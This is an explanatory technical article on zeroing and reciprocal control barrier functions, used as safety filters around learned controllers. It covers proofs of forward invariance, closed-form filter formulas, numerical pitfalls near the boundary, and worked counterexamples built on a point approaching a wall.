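# Zeroing and reciprocal control barrier functions: how they behave at the boundary of a safe set, and what that means for learned controllers

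## Safe sets, forward invariance and the filter around a learned controller

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of a system's state used to keep the system inside a chosen set of safe states. It turns the requirement "stay inside" into an inequality on the control input, the quantity a controller sets from moment to moment, such as a motor torque or a commanded speed. A safety filter checks whether the input requested by another controller satisfies this inequality, and changes the input only if it doesn't. The other controller can be a hand-tuned law, a human pilot or a neural network trained by trial and error, and nobody needs to have proved it safe. Engineers have put such filters on cruise control systems, walking robots and quadrotors. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flying one on a modified F-16 fighter jet.

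There are two kinds of barrier: reciprocal barriers, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set, and zeroing barriers, which fall to zero there. Both rely on the same small body of theory, which is about seventy years older than the filters.

### The system and its safe set

The theory covers systems of the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state (positions, speeds and so on), the prime marks a rate of change in time, and u is the control input. The drift f(x) is what the state does when the input is zero, and g(x) describes how the input pushes it. Because u enters linearly, engineers call such a system control-affine. They usually also assume that f and g are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state these functions change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. If the controller has the same property, each starting state has exactly one trajectory.

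A simple example is a point at distance x from a wall, with its velocity as the input. Then x' = u, so f = 0 and g = 1. Suppose a learned policy (a controller obtained by training) always outputs u = −1, which would move the point straight at the wall at unit speed.

The safe set C contains the states x where a function h satisfies h(x) ≥ 0. States with h(x) > 0 form its interior, and states with h(x) = 0 form its boundary. For the wall, we can use h(x) = x. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives a less trivial example from adaptive cruise control, h = D − τv, where D is the gap to the car ahead, v is the speed of the following car and τ is a minimum time headway. The state is safe while the gap is at least the distance the following car covers in τ seconds.

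Safety now has a precise meaning. The set C is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C for as long as the trajectory exists. (The last clause is needed because some nonlinear systems run off to infinity in finite time, and invariance alone does not prevent that.)

Some desired safe sets cannot be made invariant. A car two metres from a wall at motorway speed satisfies "distance greater than zero" but cannot stop in time, so that condition is the wrong safe set for a car with limited brakes. To avoid this problem, Singletary and colleagues start with a small set in which a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, can certainly keep the system. They then enlarge it to include every state from which the manoeuvre returns the system to the small set within a fixed time without breaking a limit on the way.

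To see how the input affects safety, differentiate h along a trajectory. The chain rule gives

h' = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

L_f h and L_g h are called Lie derivatives. L_f h is the rate at which the drift changes h, and L_g h is the amount that each unit of input adds to h'. For the wall, L_f h = 0 and L_g h = 1, so h' = u.

The relative degree of h is the number of times it must be differentiated before the input appears. In the wall example, where the input u is the point's velocity, it is one. If u were the point's acceleration instead, h' would be the velocity v and u would first appear in h'' = u, so the relative degree would be two. An inequality on h' is then useless for choosing an input, because at any given state either every input satisfies it or none does. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues describes a remedy, the exponential CBF, which constrains the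 higher derivative instead. For the accelerating point, it requires u ≥ −(p₁ + p₂)v − p₁p₂x, with p₁ and p₂ positive. The guarantee also requires v + p₁x ≥ 0 at the start, which means the point must not be moving towards the wall faster than p₁ times its distance from it.

### Nagumo's theorem

In 1942 Mitio Nagumo presented a paper in German on where the solutions of differential equations can go, now available in English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024). Its first theorem applies to any closed set and any continuous velocity field. From each point of the set, some solution stays inside for a while if and only if each point has slightly later points of the set in directions arbitrarily close to the velocity there. Loosely, the velocity must never point out of the set. A later theorem adds a Lipschitz-type condition, under which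 every solution that starts in the set stays inside permanently.

Control engineers use a version specialised to sets of the form h(x) ≥ 0. For a system x' = f(x) with unique solutions,

C is forward invariant if and only if h'(x) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0,

provided that ∇h(x) ≠ 0 at every such x. The proviso is the gradient condition. Without it the test can pass a system that walks straight out of the set, as Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, show with an example that fits the wall exactly. Describe the safe side of the wall by h(x) = x³ in place of h(x) = x. The set is the same. Under the learned policy x' = −1, so h' = 3x²·(−1) = −3x², which is zero at x = 0. The inequality holds on the boundary and the point goes through the wall anyway. With h(x) = x the test gives h' = −1 and correctly fails.

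So the theorem depends on the formula chosen for h as well as on the set. The 2019 overview notes that an earlier statement of the main CBF theorem left out the gradient condition, although the proof relied on it. If h' is strictly positive on the boundary, the condition holds automatically, because h' = ∇h·f cannot be positive where the gradient is zero.

Nagumo's inequality constrains the velocity only on the boundary. This is enough to verify a system whose controller is already fixed, but it works poorly for designing a controller. In the wall example, the policy could run at full speed until x = 0 and would then have to stop instantly. Konda and colleagues point out that a constraint active only on such a thin set can make the controller discontinuous and sensitive to sensor noise and model error. A usable condition has to take effect before the state reaches the boundary, and proving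 that it works requires a second tool.

### The comparison lemma

The tool reduces a trajectory in many dimensions to a single number, the value of h along it. If w(t) solves the scalar equation w' = q(w) with w(0) = w₀, and η(t) is any differentiable function with η(0) ≥ w₀ and η' ≥ q(η), then η(t) ≥ w(t) for as long as both exist.

The proof in Konda and colleagues replaces w with a slightly lower function r(t), which starts at w₀ − ε and satisfies r' = q(r) − ε, where ε > 0. At the start, η is strictly above r. If the two ever met, η' would be strictly greater than r' at the first meeting, so η would have been below r just before it. That is impossible, because η is above r until they first meet. So η stays above r for every ε. As ε goes to zero, r converges to w, so η never falls below w.

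Now take η = h along a trajectory, and suppose that h' ≥ −γh for some constant γ > 0. The equation w' = −γw has the solution w₀e^(−γt), so

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))e^(−γt)

and a trajectory that starts in the interior never reaches the boundary in finite time. Nobody had to solve the original system.

If the scalar equation has several solutions from the same starting value, the lemma holds only for the lowest of them. In the cubic example, h' = −3h^(2/3), and the equation w' = −3w^(2/3) with w(0) = 0 has both w = 0 and w = −t³ as solutions. The first suggests safety, but the point follows the second through the wall. Solutions can branch this way because w^(2/3) is infinitely steep at zero. A locally Lipschitz right-hand side rules this out.

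### From "never closer" to "closer, but slowly"

Mathematicians and engineers rediscovered Nagumo's condition several times, including Bony and Brezis around 1970. It reappeared in the 2000s as barrier certificates, functions used to prove that a system with both continuous motion and discrete jumps never enters an unsafe region. The word "barrier" came from optimization, where a term added to the objective keeps a search away from forbidden regions. A control version followed in 2007, which required that some input give h' ≥ 0.

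Requiring h' ≥ 0 over the whole safe set is far too strong. In the wall example, it means u ≥ 0, so a point that starts ten metres away can never move to nine metres. In general, the state can enter any inner set {h ≥ c} but can't leave it. Barriers that become infinite at the edge had the same problem, because engineers required B never to increase. If B = 1/h, then B' = −h'/h², so B' ≤ 0 is equivalent to h' ≥ 0.

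The repair was to let the state approach the boundary at a rate that shrinks to nothing as it arrives. The rate comes from a gain function α: a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, which the literature calls class K (or extended class K if α also accepts negative arguments). A conference paper of 2014 on cruise control introduced the relaxed condition for reciprocal barriers. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, a paper that appeared in its journal in 2017, set out both forms:

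- reciprocal: B' ≤ α(1/B)
- zeroing: h' ≥ −α(h)

Deep inside the set, the right-hand side of the zeroing condition is very negative, so the condition hardly restricts the control input. On the boundary, h = 0 and α(0) = 0, so the condition becomes Nagumo's. The extra requirements in the interior add little, because if C is closed and bounded, h satisfies the gradient condition, and some controller keeps C invariant, then h satisfies the zeroing condition on C for a suitable α.

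The control community largely overlooked an earlier version of this idea. *On the similarities between Control Barrier Functions and Behavior Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ögren, 2021) revisits a 2006 paper on strike missions by unmanned aircraft, also with Ögren as first author. The 2006 paper kept several quantities V below bounds b by requiring V' ≤ (b − V)/k, where k is a time constant. Setting V = −h and b = 0 gives h' ≥ −h/k, which is the zeroing condition with a linear gain. For a single objective, the two theories permit the same inputs. The 2014–2017 work allowed any gain function but lacked the 2006 scheme's ranking of objectives by priority.

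### The safety filter in closed form

Let k(x) be the input that the learned policy requests. The safety filter returns the nearest input that meets the barrier condition:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The cost is quadratic in u and the constraint linear, which makes this a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers solve fast enough to repeat at every control step. With one constraint and no limits on the input, nobody needs a solver at all. Write

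a = L_f h + L_g h k + α(h),  b = ‖L_g h‖²

so that a is the margin by which the requested input meets the condition (negative if it fails), and b measures the input's leverage. Introduce a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the constraint. At the optimum u − k − λ(L_g h)ᵀ = 0, so the filter can only push along the direction in which the input raises h. Also, either λ = 0 or the constraint holds with equality.

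If a ≥ 0, the request already passes; λ = 0 and u = k. If a < 0, the constraint must hold with equality. Substituting u = k + λ(L_g h)ᵀ into it gives a + bλ = 0, hence λ = −a/b. Both cases fit in one line, the formula that Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem*, use as their starting point:

u = k + max(0, −a/b)(L_g h)ᵀ

When b = 0, the input has no effect on the condition, and the filter passes the requested input through unchanged. This is harmless if h is a CBF, because the definition requires some allowed input to meet the condition at every state concerned, so here the drift alone must meet it. The formula has a kink where a = 0, so the filtered controller is continuous but not smooth. This complicates designs that need to differentiate the controller, for instance to build a barrier for a larger system.

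Explicit formulas are also useful where a solver is impractical, and *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In aircraft, a solver would have to be certified for every flight condition. In reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thousands of simulated copies may each need a filtered action at every step. Mestres and colleagues extend the closed form to any number of constraints by dividing the state space into regions according to which constraints bind. The number of possible regions grows combinatorially, so their method calls a solver only when the state crosses from one region to another.

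For the wall, take α(h) = h. The zeroing condition is then u ≥ −x: the point may approach no faster than its remaining distance. With k = −1 the formula gives a = x − 1 and b = 1, so

u = −1 + max(0, 1 − x) = max(−1, −x)

When x > 1, the filter leaves the policy's input unchanged. Closer to the wall, it slows the point down. A point released at x = 3 would hit the wall at time 3 without the filter. With the filter, it reaches x = 1 at time 2 and then follows x = e^(−(t−2)), so it approaches the wall but never reaches it. It is at about x = 0.37 at time 3 and x = 0.05 at time 5. A steeper gain α(h) = γh changes the filtered input to max(−1, −γx), so the filter first intervenes at x = 1/γ. With γ = 10, the point moves at full speed until it is 0.1 units from the wall.

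### Why a learned policy ends up at the boundary

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to maximize the average total reward per run. A penalty for leaving the safe set is only one term in that total, so gains elsewhere can outweigh it. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list the lack of guaranteed constraint satisfaction among the method's main weaknesses compared with classical control.

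The rewards often favour the edge as well. In a standard exercise, a learner crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. The shortest route scores best, and it runs right along the cliff. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of acting perfectly from the next step on, finds that route, but it sometimes falls during training because one move in ten is random. Sarsa, a related algorithm, takes its own random moves into account and learns a longer path away from the cliff, which scores better while the random moves continue. If the random moves fade out, both algorithms settle on the route along the edge.

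Singletary and colleagues argue that real machines must also work at the limit of the safe region in fast driving, agile robotics and hard aerial manoeuvres, and that a safety system that trips early and takes over completely would defeat the purpose. A barrier filter suits these tasks because it smoothly slows any approach to the boundary of a known safe set, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes.

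The filter slows the point's approach to the wall but does not change the learned policy's output. At x = 0.05 the policy still outputs u = −1, so the filter must correct this by 0.95, and by nearly 1 from then on. The point therefore spends almost all of a long run in a thin strip beside the wall, the only place where a small error in the model, sensors or timing could carry it across. Training with a filter does not necessarily fix the policy. In the experiments in *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained only with the filter on did markedly worse once the filter was off.

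The F-16 flights tested a barrier under the same kind of sustained pressure, with a human pilot in place of the network. Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, the pilot sometimes deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. Its filter blended the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program, so the result is stronger evidence for the barrier approach than for the formula above.

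## Reciprocal barriers: a function that becomes infinite at the boundary

Because a reciprocal barrier B is finite in the interior of the safe set and infinite at its boundary, a trajectory that starts in the interior stays there if and only if B stays finite along it. *Safety Embedded Control of Nonlinear Systems via Barrier States* (2021) states this equivalence as a proposition. To keep a learned policy from reaching the boundary, a filter therefore has to keep B finite.

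### Two standard forms and one definition

Engineers took two functions over from optimization. The inverse form, also known as the Carroll barrier, is B = 1/h. The logarithmic form is

B = −log(h/(1 + h)) = log(1 + 1/h)

where the 1 + h keeps B positive even when h is large. Both are infinite at h = 0 but climb at very different rates. At h = 0.001 the inverse form equals 1,000 and the logarithmic form 6.9.

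Ames and colleagues gave a definition in 2016 that covers both. A continuously differentiable function B on the interior of C is a reciprocal barrier if there are three gain functions α₁, α₂ and α₃ such that, at every interior state,

1/α₁(h) ≤ B ≤ 1/α₂(h)  and  B' ≤ α₃(h)

The lower bound forces B to infinity at the boundary, because α₁(h) goes to zero with h. The upper bound allows B to be large only where h is small. The inequality on B' is the barrier condition. For a system with an input, B is a reciprocal CBF if at every interior state some allowed input gives L_f B + L_g B u ≤ α₃(h).

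The inverse form fits the definition with α₁(h) = α₂(h) = h. For the logarithmic form, both functions are 1/log(1 + 1/h), which rises from zero as h does. The definition in *Scaling-Based Reciprocal Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Mobile Robots* (Han and Wang, 2026) requires only that B is positive, that it becomes infinite at the boundary, and that B' ≤ α(1/B) is achievable for some gain function α.

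### Why B stays finite

Suppose that a trajectory starts in the interior and that the barrier condition holds along it. The proof by Ames and colleagues begins by removing h from the condition. Since B ≤ 1/α₂(h), the value of h is at most α₂⁻¹(1/B), and so

B' ≤ α₃(α₂⁻¹(1/B)) = α(1/B)

Inverting and composing gain functions always gives another gain function, so α is one too.

Now compare B with the solution of a scalar equation that starts from the same value:

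y' = α(1/y),  y(0) = B(x(0))

The comparison lemma, with its inequalities reversed, gives B(x(t)) ≤ y(t), provided that the equation has only one solution from that start. A Lipschitz condition would ensure this, but α need not satisfy one. The solution is still unique because α(1/y) falls as y rises. If one solution were above another, it would grow more slowly, so the gap between them could not widen, and solutions that start equal stay equal.

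The next step is to show that y is finite at every finite time. Ames and colleagues substitute z = 1/y, which gives z' = −α(z)z², and show that z approaches zero without ever arriving. There is also a direct way to see it. Since y never decreases, its growth rate α(1/y) never exceeds the initial rate, so

y(t) ≤ y(0) + α(1/y(0))t

and a quantity that grows at most linearly can't become infinite in finite time.

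It remains to return to h. Because 1/α₁(h) ≤ B ≤ y(t), we have α₁(h) ≥ 1/y(t) > 0, and therefore h > 0. (Strictly, this is an argument by contradiction, because B exists only in the interior. If the state first reached the boundary at time T, B would have to grow past every limit just before T, yet it never exceeds y(T).)

Han and Wang give a shorter proof that applies the linear bound directly to B, without the comparison lemma. They take M to be the larger of B(x(0)) and 1. Whenever B is above M, it grows no faster than α(1/M), so up to any time T it is at most M + α(1/M)T. The proof shows that invariance requires only a cap on the growth rate of B, so the condition in the definition is stricter than invariance requires. For example, the condition B' ≤ 5 would also keep the state in the interior, even though it does not tighten near the boundary.

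### The point and the wall

For the wall, take B = 1/x and α₃(h) = γh. Since x' = u, the chain rule gives B' = −u/x². The barrier condition is −u/x² ≤ γx, and multiplying by x² turns it into

u ≥ −γx³

The learned policy requests u = −1, so the filter returns max(−1, −γx³). With γ = 1, it first intervenes at x = 1. From there x' = −x³, so 1/x² grows at the constant rate of 2, and a point that is at x = 1 at time 0 follows

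x = 1/√(1 + 2t)

The point approaches the wall much more slowly than under the zeroing condition with α(h) = h. Released at x = 3, it again reaches x = 1 at time 2, but at time 5 it is still 0.38 from the wall, whereas with the zeroing filter it was within 0.05.

Along this path B = √(1 + 2t), which grows without limit, and the gradient of B has size 1/x² = 1 + 2t, which grows faster still. The input stays between −1 and 0 and tends to 0, so the filter never has to correct the policy by more than 1. Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas, in *High-order Barrier Functions*, call it a major limitation of reciprocal barriers that they require a large control signal near the boundary. The wall is a counterexample. For B = 1/h in general,

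B' = −(L_f h + L_g h u)/h²

and the factor 1/h² multiplies the drift and the input alike, so it cancels when the filter solves for u. Inputs can still become large near a boundary, for instance where a strong drift meets an input with little leverage, but the infinite value of B is not by itself the cause.

### Dividing by a vanishing number

The cancellation is algebraic, so a program that evaluates B and its gradient as written must still compute 1/h and 1/h² first. Ames and colleagues introduced their zeroing barrier partly because such unbounded values are awkward in real-time and embedded controllers.

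Outright overflow is a remote danger in double precision, where 1/h² exceeds the largest number only once h is below about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. It is a much nearer one in the 16-bit half-precision format that many neural networks use. The largest number there is 65,504, so 1/h² overflows once h falls below about 0.004. The cruise-control example in the 2016 paper shows what can follow. With the logarithmic barrier, one input that meets the condition is

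u = −(L_f B − γ/B)/L_g B,  with L_g B = τ/(M h(1 + h))

where M is the car's mass and τ the time headway. As h goes to zero, L_g B becomes infinite, and L_f B generally does too, while their ratio stays moderate. If both overflow, the program divides infinity by infinity and has no braking force to apply.

The quadratic program becomes poorly conditioned long before any number overflows. At h = 0.001 in the wall example, the coefficient of u in the constraint has size 10⁶ and the right-hand side is 0.001. Other constraints in the same program, such as a speed limit, may have coefficients near 1. A solver that multiplies constraint rows together then handles numbers that differ by a factor of 10¹², in arithmetic that carries about sixteen digits.

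The logarithmic form looks like a cure, because for a given h its value and gradient are smaller. But the choice of barrier also changes how small h gets. With the condition B' ≤ γ/B, both forms can grow as fast as √(2γt + B(x(0))²), and the logarithmic form reaches any given large value only when the state is far closer to the boundary. For the wall, with γ = 1 and the policy pushing from x = 1 at time 0, the two filters give:

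| Time | Distance, inverse form | Gradient size, inverse form | Distance, logarithmic form | Gradient size, logarithmic form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 21 | 0.011 | 87 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 201 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁶ |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 2,001 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

At time 100 the two barriers have almost the same value, about 14, but the gradient of the logarithmic one is thousands of times larger. Before time 700, the point under the logarithmic barrier is less than 10⁻¹⁶ from the wall. If the program stores the wall's position as 1 and finds x by subtraction, double precision can no longer distinguish the point from the wall. The computed h is then exactly zero, and the next evaluation of B divides by zero.

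The simplest remedy is to multiply the condition by h² before coding it, as in u ≥ −γx³, which contains no division. This works for a filter, which needs only the inequality, but not for calculations that use the value of B itself, for example as a training penalty. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (Wang, Guo et al., 2025) addresses the same singularity in a different design, which adds a 1/h term to a zeroing condition, by replacing 1/h with 1/(h + σ) for a small positive σ. Choosing σ requires an upper bound on the disturbance, which the original design did not need. In a plain reciprocal barrier, the same substitution would weaken the guarantee, because B would become infinite at h = −σ instead of h = 0. A finite B would then prove only that h > −σ.

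### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers trajectories that start in the interior. At a state with h = 0, B is undefined, so there is no condition to impose. If h is an aircraft's altitude, for example, this is the case when the aircraft is on the runway. Han and Wang therefore describe their result as invariance of the interior, not of the whole safe set.

The guarantee also lasts only as long as the trajectory exists, and this proviso can hide a failure. If the input is the point's acceleration, the relative degree is two and B = 1/x is useless on its own. Ames and colleagues repair this by adding a bounded function of the velocity v, and their suggested function gives B = 1/x + arctan(v) + π/2. Then

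B' = −v/x² + u/(1 + v²)

and the condition B' ≤ γ/B sets an upper limit on u. Take γ = 1 and a point at x = 1 moving towards the wall at v = −1. The limit is about −0.88, so every permitted input accelerates the point towards the wall. If u stays at its limit, the velocity becomes infinite at about time 0.3, with the point roughly halfway there. B is still finite, so the theorem holds, but only because the trajectory has ceased to exist. Changing the sign of the arctangent produces a filter that brakes. The theorem does not distinguish the two, since it requires only that the added function be bounded and nonnegative with a slope that is never zero. The 2016 paper does warn that its conditions do not ensure trajectories that last for all time.

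The formulas are misleading outside the safe set. Just past the boundary, the logarithmic form is undefined because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. The inverse form has the wrong sign, with B equal to 100 at x = 0.01 and −100 at x = −0.01. An alarm that goes off when B is large would therefore miss a point that had already left the safe set.

States do end up there in practice, because an infinite B exerts no force. Near the boundary the condition only cuts the permitted speed of approach, and any push that the model leaves out comes on top. At x = 0.1 the filter with γ = 1 allows the point to approach at 0.001. An unmodelled drift of 0.01 towards the wall would carry it through in less than ten units of time. Wang and colleagues saw such crossings in a simulation of a second-order linear system with B = 1/h, where a disturbance of 3 sin(t) drove trajectories out of the safe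 set. (It did the same to their zeroing barrier.)

The reciprocal theorem does not guarantee that the state will return to the safe set after leaving it, because every step of the proof assumes h > 0. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues say that engineers usually prefer h to B because h is well defined outside the safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) also uses barriers that are zero on the boundary to analyse the effects of disturbances.

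A barrier term can still be useful if it becomes infinite somewhere other than the edge of the safe set. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) simulate a point that should stay 3 metres from the origin, with a wall at 1 metre. They combine a zeroing barrier at the 3-metre mark with a term that becomes infinite at the wall. A point that starts at 2 metres must move outward at 6 metres per second or more, twice the speed that an ordinary zeroing barrier with the same gain requires. The required speed, which is the control input in this design, grows without limit as the point gets closer to the wall. Moon and colleagues prove that, if the input is unlimited, a point starting between the wall and the 3-metre mark never touches the wall and converges to the safe distance.

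## Zeroing barriers: a function that is zero at the boundary

A zeroing barrier avoids the singularity of a reciprocal barrier by using h itself, which has an ordinary finite value at every state. In 2016 Ames and colleagues gave this definition. A continuously differentiable function h is a zeroing barrier for C if there are a gain function α and a set D containing C such that

h'(x) ≥ −α(h(x)) at every x in D

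If D extends beyond C, α must also be defined for negative arguments. α(h) is negative wherever h is negative, because α is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. For a system with an input, h is a zeroing CBF if at every state in D some allowed input satisfies the inequality.

The definition doesn't specify D or how steep α is at zero, and both affect the guarantee. D can be C itself or an open set around C, which includes at least a thin strip of unsafe states. The function α can be infinitely steep at zero, as the square root is. Xu and colleagues ruled out such functions in their robustness paper by requiring α to be locally Lipschitz.

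For the wall, the linear-gain filter max(−1, −γx) works on both sides of the boundary and does not divide by h. With γ = 1, it returns 0 at x = 0. At x = −0.1 it returns +0.1, which moves the point back towards the safe side.

### Two proofs of invariance

Suppose the controller is fixed and the resulting system x' = f(x) is locally Lipschitz. On the boundary, the barrier condition reduces to Nagumo's inequality, h' ≥ 0, so C is forward invariant if the gradient condition also holds.

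This proof uses only the gradient condition and the values of h' on the boundary, so it doesn't depend on the shape of α or on anything outside C. De Sa, Ong and Ames (2025), in *From Bundles to Backstepping*, show the role of the gradient condition. Near a boundary point where the gradient is nonzero, one can choose coordinates in which C is a half-space, the set where one coordinate is at least zero. The inequality h' ≥ 0 then means that the velocity on the boundary has no component pointing out of the half-space. Where the gradient is zero, h' is zero for every velocity, so the inequality holds even for a velocity that points straight out of C.

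Tan and colleagues caution that the usual form of Nagumo's theorem assumes that solutions exist for all time. Brezis's version drops this assumption and gives invariance for as long as each solution exists. If C is compact (closed and bounded), a solution that stays in C remains bounded, so it exists for all time.

The other proof uses the comparison lemma. Let α be locally Lipschitz and D open, and let w solve

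w' = −α(w),  w(0) = h(x(0)) ≥ 0

The constant w = 0 also solves this equation. Under a Lipschitz condition, two different solutions never meet, so w cannot cross zero. The lemma then gives h(x(t)) ≥ w(t) ≥ 0, so the trajectory stays in C. De Sa and colleagues assume here that D is open because the lemma applies only if the inequality holds along the whole trajectory, and the proof can't assume in advance that the trajectory stays in C.

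The comparison proof needs no gradient condition, so it also covers safe sets with corners. Konda and colleagues give the example h = x₁x₂, for which C consists of two opposite quadrants of the plane. The gradient is zero at the origin, where they meet. For the system x₁' = −ax₁ + bx₂, x₂' = cx₁ − dx₂, with nonnegative constants,

h' = −(a + d)x₁x₂ + bx₂² + cx₁² ≥ −(a + d)h

on the whole plane, so C is invariant.

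An open D is enough, even if α is not Lipschitz. Suppose that a trajectory starts in C and later has h < 0. Just after h was last zero, it must have been negative and falling. But at states in D with h < 0, the barrier condition requires h' ≥ −α(h) > 0, so h can only rise there.

If α is Lipschitz, the condition is nearly enough to keep trajectories in C even when D is not open. Suppose D = C. A trajectory that starts in the interior satisfies h ≥ w > 0 for as long as it is in C, so it never reaches the boundary and cannot leave. A trajectory that starts at a boundary point is the limit of trajectories that start at nearby interior points, and C is closed, so it stays in C too. This second argument fails if the boundary point has no interior points near it. For example, if h = −x², C is the single point x = 0. There h' = 0 whatever the velocity, so the condition holds for every gain function,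 yet a point moving at x' = −1 leaves C immediately. The 2016 paper excludes such sets by assuming that C is the closure of its interior.

### States outside the safe set

When D is open, the barrier condition also governs what happens after the state has left C. Define

V(x) = 0 in C,  V(x) = −h(x) outside C

At states in D but outside C, V is positive and

V' = −h' ≤ α(h) = α(−V) < 0

so V falls until the state is back at the boundary or approaches it in the limit. Control theorists call such a V a Lyapunov function: it is zero on a target set, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along trajectories. Ames and colleagues and Xu and colleagues conclude that C is asymptotically stable, meaning that states that start close to C stay close and converge to it. They require either that C is compact or that solutions exist for all time.

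In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues stress the practical value of this result. Noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of its safe set, and the same inequality then drives it back towards the set. Suppose that x = 0 marks a line painted a little way in front of the wall, and that a gust has pushed the point to x = −0.1. The learned policy still outputs −1, but the filter with γ = 1 replaces this with −x, so x = −0.1e^(−t). After 3 units of time the point is still 0.005 beyond the line, and with this gain it keeps approaching the line without ever reaching it.

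When C is unbounded, a solution that starts outside C may never approach it, even if the barrier condition holds and the solution exists for all time. For example, let a point (x, y) in the plane move with x' = 1 and y' = 0, and let h = −ye^(−x). The safe set is the lower half-plane, y ≤ 0. Then h' = ye^(−x) = −h, so the barrier condition holds everywhere with α(h) = h. The gradient condition also holds, and every solution exists for all time. Yet a point that starts at y = 1 stays at distance 1 from C. V = ye^(−x) goes to zero only because the point drifts to the right, where h is flatter. Konda and colleagues and Tan and colleagues rule this out by requiring V to lie between two gain functions of the distance to C. The wall example meets this requirement, although its safe set is also unbounded, because there V is exactly the distance to C.

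Attraction is also a stronger property than invariance. Konda and colleagues consider x' = x with h = x. A point that starts at x ≥ 0 never becomes negative, but one that starts at x < 0 moves further away. No gain function can satisfy the barrier condition on an open D, because the condition requires h to rise outside C.

With an input, the pull from outside may be impossible to provide. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023), in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, consider a point with position p, velocity v and acceleration u, and the barrier h = 1 − p² − v². Here

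h' = −2pv − 2vu

Inside C, some u always meets the condition. But if the point is at rest just outside, say at p = 1.01 and v = 0, then h' = 0 for every u, and the condition demands a positive value. Alyaseen and colleagues call h a strong CBF if some open D works and a weak one if none does. A weak CBF can still keep states in C, provided that a sufficiently regular controller meets its condition, but it offers no general guarantee of return. (In this example the filter that uses the least input is discontinuous at p = 1, v = 0.)

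### No margin on the boundary

On the boundary, the condition is h' ≥ 0 for any α, so a lower gain adds no margin there. At x = 0, the filter changes the policy's output from −1 to 0. Any unmodelled drift towards the wall then carries the point across it, by a distance that depends on the drift and the gain.

*Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (De Sa and Ames, 2026) distinguishes velocities that are tangent to the boundary (h' = 0) from those that point inward (h' > 0). If the velocity points inward everywhere on the boundary, a trajectory that starts there enters the interior immediately. De Sa and Ames call h a strict CBF if, at every state in C, some input satisfies the barrier condition with > in place of ≥. For a control-affine system with unlimited inputs, a strict CBF guarantees a smooth controller that meets the strict inequality on an open set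 around C. A strict CBF also implies the gradient condition.

But a strict CBF only guarantees that some inputs satisfy the condition with a margin. The safety filter returns the allowed input closest to the requested one, so when it changes the request, the condition holds with equality. At the wall, the filter still returns 0 even though every positive u is available.

Without strictness, there may be no continuous controller that meets the condition. *Viscosity CBFs* (2025) gives an example in which C is the unit disc, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Inside the disc the state moves only vertically, with x₂' = u, and the only allowed inputs are −1 and +1. Then h' = −2x₂u, and choosing u to push towards the horizontal axis gives h' = 2|x₂| ≥ 0, so the condition holds at every state in C. It also holds outside, where the example adds an inward drift. But at the rightmost point (1, 0), only u = 0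 would hold the state in place, and both allowed inputs move it along the vertical tangent and out of the disc.

The example satisfies the gradient condition and has an open D, but it does not contradict the invariance theorem, because the theorem assumes a Lipschitz controller. A controller with only two possible values is continuous only if it is constant, and neither constant value meets the condition throughout the disc.

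### The barrier h = x³

With h = x³ in place of h = x, Nagumo's boundary inequality holds at the wall even though the point goes through it. If D = C, the full zeroing condition holds as well. Take α(r) = 3r^(2/3), which is strictly increasing and zero at zero. Under the learned policy, x' = −1 and

h' = −3x² = −3(x³)^(2/3) = −α(h)

at every x ≥ 0. The inequality holds throughout C, with equality, and a point released at x = 1 passes through the wall at time 1 without slowing down.

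A filter built on this barrier would never change the policy's action, even though h and α satisfy the 2016 definition. The filter's constraint is 3x²u ≥ −3x², which reduces to u ≥ −1 when x > 0 and to 0 ≥ 0 when x = 0.

Three assumptions each exclude the example:

- The gradient condition fails, because the gradient 3x² is zero at x = 0.
- No open D works. At x = −0.1, h = −0.001 and h' = −0.03, whereas any gain function would require h' > 0.
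- No Lipschitz α works. The condition needs α(h) ≥ 3h^(2/3), so α(h)/h must be at least 3/h^(1/3). That is 300 at h = 10⁻⁶ and grows without limit as h goes to zero, while for a Lipschitz α the ratio stays bounded.

The example also fails the reciprocal condition. With B = 1/h = 1/x³, the policy gives B' = 3/x⁴, which becomes infinite at the wall, but the condition requires B' ≤ γh, and γh shrinks to zero there. In terms of h, the condition is h' ≥ −γh³, or −3x² ≥ −γx⁹, which is false near the wall. No other reciprocal barrier can satisfy the condition either, because the reciprocal theorem proves that the interior is invariant without requiring a gradient condition, and here the interior is not invariant.

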